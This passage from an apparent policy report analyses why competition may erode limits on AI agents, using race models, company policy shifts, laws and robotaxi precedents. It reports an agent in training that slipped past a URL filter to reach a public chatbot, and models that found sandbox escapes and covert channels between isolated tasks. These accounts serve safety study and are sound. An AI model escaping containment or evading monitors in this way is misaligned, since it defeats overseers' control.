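A country might gladly accept part of the growth gap in the RAND model in exchange for safer AI. But individual companies decide how far to restrict their own systems, and a company that expects to lose customers to a competitor with less restricted agents may drop limits that it would prefer everyone to keep.

### When dropping a limit pays

In an invented example, two firms sell AI agents, and each earns 50 a year while both keep their agents to bounded tasks. A firm that drops its limits takes g from its rival, because its agents can do more. It also causes accidents that cost both firms a on average, for instance because customers start to distrust all agents. The table shows what one firm earns:

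| | Rival keeps its limits | Rival drops its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its limits | 50 | 50 − g − a |
| Firm drops its limits | 50 + g − a | 50 − 2a |

Dropping the limits changes a firm's earnings by g − a, whatever its rival does. If g is 10 and a is 4, each firm gains 6 by dropping its limits, so both drop them and end up with 42. If g is 3 and a is still 4, each firm would lose 1 by dropping its limits, so both keep them and earn 50.

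The size of g depends largely on the capability penalty. If limits barely affect what agents can do, few customers have a reason to switch. If the penalty is negative, as it was for Kumar and colleagues' hand-built workflows, the firm that drops its limits should lose customers. But buyers can misjudge the penalty. An unrestricted agent may look impressive in a demonstration but make mistakes that the buyer notices only months later, so g can be large even when the true penalty is small.

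The example also assumes that the extra income comes from the rival. If freer agents instead brought each firm 10 of new business, both firms would drop their limits and earn 50 + 10 − 8 = 52. Competition would then have removed limits that cost the firms more than they saved, although the accidents might still harm people outside the firms.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the usual view that a race gives each side a selfish reason to hurry, arguing that people overestimate the gains from racing and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. The second point changes the calculation in the example. With g at 10, a firm that expects its rival to copy it at once would get 42 by dropping its limits and 50 by keeping them, so it should keep them. If the rival takes a year to respond, the firm that drops its limits gains 6 in the first year and loses 8 in every later one. Only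 a firm that was very impatient, or that expected to win the whole market before the rival could react, would accept that. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, similarly argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

### Models of a race

The best-known model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, which determines how likely it is to avoid a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so its score in the race is

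score = c − s

In the model, the team with the highest score wins, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing.

Suppose the leader is ahead in capability by Δ and chooses safety s. The follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which is then its chance of winning without a disaster. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s × (1 − e). The follower therefore stays behind only if the leader's safety is no higher than

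s = Δ ÷ e

With a lead of 0.2 and total enmity (e = 1), the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If e is 0.4, it can maintain 0.5 with the same lead. More competitors usually mean a smaller lead. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two teams is a third with two teams and a sixth with five.

The penalty for safety also matters. If a new technique halves the speed lost per unit of safety, the same lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that developers measure how much performance safer designs lose on realistic tasks and then work to improve it. Some safer designs have no penalty. For example, models that write out their reasoning perform better and are also easier to oversee.

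Robert Trager and colleagues have modeled how developers trade safety against performance. They point out that when safety takes fewer resources to achieve, a developer can put the freed resources into performance, which may bring new risks. For example, a company with a better automated check on an agent's actions might give the agent more access. Accidents would then fall by less than if access had stayed the same, and could even increase.

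Newer models differ on whether fear of a disaster slows a race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. The firms can race forever if the risk is low, but they won't race if it is high. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), however, the players race no matter how large the catastrophe would be.

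The disagreement probably depends on whether one more reckless firm adds to the danger. If a rival will release an equally dangerous system anyway, a firm that holds back gives up the prize without preventing the disaster, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect its decision. In the two-firm example, each firm that drops its limits adds its own accidents, so a large enough value of a always keeps firms from dropping them. This example seems closer to companies whose agents delete files or send false invoices, because a firm that restrains its own agents avoids those accidents whatever its rivals do. It may be a worse fit for a single catastrophe that any one developer could cause.

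The models also differ on secrecy. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to hold each other to a slower pace. Both results make sense given how often the competitors choose. In the earlier model, the teams choose once, so a follower that knows exactly how far behind it is can work out how much safety to give up. When firms meet repeatedly, each can hold back on condition that the other does, but only if it can see what the other is doing.

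*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human players who had fallen behind chose unsafe development more often, and that players also responded to their opponent's previous choice. A game can't show how a company with lawyers, customers and a reputation would behave, but the result suggests watching the companies in second and third place more closely than the leader.

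### The evolutionary argument

Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection applies to AI systems even though they have no genes, because they vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some versions spread more than others. Companies keep and copy the systems that help them compete, and Hendrycks expects that over time these will be systems that act with less human involvement and gain influence at people's expense.

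*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on the same argument, calls such traits "selfish" even when the system intends nothing. An AI that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable AIs counts as selfish because this reduces human control. This definition makes the argument easier to defend but also weaker, since the argument can then show only that people may lose control of AI systems, not that the systems want anything.

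How quickly competition removes limits depends on how much of a disadvantage they are. Suppose that one agent in ten works without limits, and that the number of these agents grows 10% faster each year than the number of bounded ones. They would make up half of all agents after about 23 years. If their number grew 50% faster, they would reach half in between five and six years. If limits made agents more useful, the share of agents without limits would shrink.

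One objection is that buyers do the selecting, and they may prefer obedient systems. People have bred dogs for thousands of years without making them more independent than wolves. Another is that software can change all at once rather than one copy at a time. Anthropic changed Claude Code's default from step-by-step approval to an automated check for three plans on a single day, and a developer or a government could restore a limit just as quickly.

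Hendrycks can reply that developers and governments are also competing, and that those who restore limits lose ground to those who don't. That reply again depends on whether g is larger than a. The evolutionary argument adds a reason to worry about delay in restoring limits, since the overview predicts that AI systems will become embedded in society in ways that people can't reverse. But Hendrycks also proposes institutions that encourage cooperation and constraints on AI systems' actions, so even on this account the erosion of limits is avoidable.

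### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic replaced that promise on 24 February 2026. The new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits Anthropic only to the first.

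Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. It often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had passed a danger threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. Governments had begun to put competitiveness and growth ahead of safety. And a single company might be unable to provide some of the strongest protections. A RAND report had described the highest level of security, against the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

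Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts competition first among the reasons for the change, though it is only part of the explanation. The policy describes a "collective action problem" in which careful developers pause and the least careful ones set the pace. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

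The policy also says that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". Anthropic had introduced its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse at what it calls reasonable cost, and it promised to maintain or improve them. So it kept the limits it had found affordable and dropped a promise that might have become very expensive. This fits the two-firm example, except that the company acted on an expected loss to rivals rather than one it had already suffered.

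The new policy still includes some promises to delay, which depend on what competitors do:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead in highly capable models, it will delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such a case, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

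The first promise closely resembles the leader's choice in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a team with a bigger lead can take more safety precautions. The second resembles the conditional restraint that can keep both firms at 50, and it has the same weakness, because Anthropic would need to know what its competitors were doing. Neither promise covers the case the models predict is most dangerous, in which several companies are close together and one of them is careless.

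Anthropic's change affected its limit on developing more powerful models. It did not loosen any restriction on what the company's deployed agents could do, so the episode is only indirect evidence about bounded tasks. Still, it shows that a voluntary limit can disappear before it has caused any loss.

Critics judged it more harshly. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered such promises by AI companies worthless. On 18 November 2026, a statement organised by Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it, and the organisers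 also cite the February decision. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Public loss of reputation is one of the few consequences a company faces for dropping a voluntary promise, but in this case it came nine months after the decision.

### The Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is about what customers may do with a model. The company wanted assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

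In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Anthropic sought a rehearing on 13 October (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November (law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

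Here the developer kept its limit, and a powerful customer punished it for that. The pressure came from the buyer's demands, not from a rival's better product, though a buyer can press much harder when other suppliers are available. In the two-firm example, such a customer increases g, because the firm that keeps its limits both loses the contract and suffers a penalty.

The appeals court's majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. If other customers agree, developers will find it harder to sell systems with limits that only the developer can remove. Limits that the customer controls, such as its own permission rules, avoid this objection but don't prevent the customer from misusing the system.

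### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI tightened its limits in the same year. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, gives two reasons for slowing down. One was a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. The other was early evidence that OpenAI's coming model Astra might be capable enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in the company's risk framework.

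Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed each kind of work separately. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

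The company then added a monitoring system. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. For likely violations of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. (As Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes, a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real motives. OpenAI said it had designed its training to reduce that risk.)

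On 20 September another agent got past its restrictions while doing a search task during training. It was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, but IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that it found a gap in the filter for internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October.

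OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. It also set its strongest models to attack the new barriers. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The company also argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

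These limits mainly concern access, and they apply more to models in training than to the agents that customers use. They came from OpenAI's own accidents, which raised its estimate of a, rather than from competition or customers' demands. The old barriers looked inadequate only once its models were capable enough to break out, so better models can be a reason to tighten limits as well as to loosen them.

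OpenAI reports that the tighter limits caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. At that rate, a company that monitored everything on a fixed computing budget would get about a sixth less work done. The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If all progress had stopped for that long, and time horizons double every 3.6 months as Faisal reports, OpenAI's models would have horizons about 15% shorter than without the pauses. The true effect could be smaller, because other research continued, or larger, because some work stayed on hold after the pauses.

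OpenAI paused alone in September, then asked for limits that would apply to other companies too. On 23 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, with developers required to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said its September pause had "a real competitive cost" and argued that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind.

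The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It would also limit how capable models are, measured by how well they predict text, rather than what people allow them to do. A company could stay below the limit and still give its agents open-ended goals, or exceed it with models kept to bounded tasks.

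### Liability and the need for reliable work

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates the incentive to race into impatience, harm that falls on others, and the contest to be first. Making firms pay for the harm they cause addresses the second, and a rule that binds all competitors addresses the third.

In the two-firm example, a firm that drops its limits does 8 of damage but bears only 4 of it. If it also had to pay for its rival's losses, it would gain from dropping the limits only when g was above 8, so a g of 10 would still be enough. If people outside the two firms lost another 4 and the firm had to compensate them as well, the threshold would rise to 12, and with a g of 10 both firms would keep their limits.

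Courts have begun to hold companies to this standard in small cases. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer its website chatbot had misinformed about a fare, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. The award was about 800 Canadian dollars, but a company whose agent can promise refunds to thousands of customers has a clear reason to limit those promises. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which expressly covers software, is due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for certain kinds of harm from defective products, and victims do not have to prove negligence.

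Liability works poorly when nobody can trace the harm to a particular agent, and it can't fully deter a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth. A firm with assets of 100 has no more to lose from an accident that does 10,000 of damage than from one that does 100.

Customers can hold limits in place without any lawsuit. The builders Pan and colleagues surveyed restricted their agents mainly because the agents were unreliable. Some race models include this pressure. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), unsafe developers may be found out and lose their customers. This protection is strongest where mistakes show up quickly, and it should weaken as agents improve. If a bank lets an agent handle refunds alone after a year without serious errors, it has loosened a limit it no longer needed rather than given in to a competitor. The two can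 look the same from outside, so it helps to ask whether the company measured the error rate before it changed the rule.

### Laws on oversight and autonomy

The EU's AI Act contains the most direct legal duty to keep people in charge of AI systems. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also be aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions.

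Under the Act, oversight has to match the system's risk, autonomy and context, so a person doesn't generally have to approve every step. An agent could carry out a long task by itself if a competent person could follow what it was doing and intervene. Many coding and office agents fall outside the high-risk categories.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The European Commission had proposed the delay because technical standards weren't ready, as part of a wider effort to reduce the regulatory burden and make European companies more competitive. Competition between economies therefore seems to have delayed a legal limit without removing it, though companies would also have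 had trouble complying on time without finished standards.

American state laws mostly require openness and leave developers to choose their own limits:

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
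| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe these provisions. None of the three laws specifies which tasks an agent may do or when a person must approve its actions. California's law lets the state fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, which makes a voluntary promise enforceable. But the developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change. The law would therefore have allowed Anthropic's February decision as long as the company explained it.

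The fines are also small for these companies. New York's law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and its maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A fine of that size alone would hardly change a decision in which g was large. The incident reports may matter more, because they give customers and competitors evidence about accidents that companies might otherwise hide.

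A federal ban would go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. The bill has not become law, and in November Casar described a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. A ban would stop American companies from competing for customers by dropping the limits it imposed, but foreign developers could still do so.

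For now, the main nationwide agreement in the United States is voluntary. At the end of September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. Outside audits could help even without penalties, since each company would know better whether its rivals were complying.

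### Robotaxis and the mapped area

Robotaxis show that a limit can last for years in a competitive market. Companies such as Waymo let their cars drive without a human driver only within a mapped area and under tested conditions, which engineers call the car's operational design domain. Within that domain, the passenger chooses the destination and the car chooses how to drive there. In the terms used for AI agents, the limit restricts the car's access but not the steps it takes.

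Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in October 2020, in about 50 square miles of the Phoenix area. By mid-2024 it covered 315 square miles there. It opened to everyone in San Francisco and Los Angeles during 2024, and in November 2025 it began taking public passengers on freeways in all three areas. Waymo relaxed its limits on area and road type in stages, as it collected evidence from the areas where its cars already drove.

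Its rival Cruise, owned by General Motors, expanded quickly in 2023. That October a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Tesla had long criticised its rivals' dependence on detailed maps, but when it launched a service in Austin in June 2025, it too kept the cars to a limited area, with an employee in the passenger seat.

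Competition failed to remove the limit on where the cars can drive because the limit mattered little to many customers and accidents were very damaging to companies. Someone who wants a ride across central Phoenix loses nothing if the car can't drive to Tucson. A serious crash is public, and investigators can usually trace it to one company. In California, the state can then take away that company's permits without any agreement among its competitors.

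Agents in offices lack several of these advantages. Nobody can draw a line on a map around the tasks an agent handles well, a wrong payment may go unnoticed for months, and no agency issues permits for most office work. The closest equivalent would be for companies to extend an agent's permissions one kind of task at a time, after enough recorded successes, and withdraw them when errors rise. Malik's system at Microsoft already uses such records to move incidents between fixed programs and a model. Insurers or auditors could ask for the same records before covering an agent that makes payments, which would give companies a reason to keep the limits until they had evidence for widening them.
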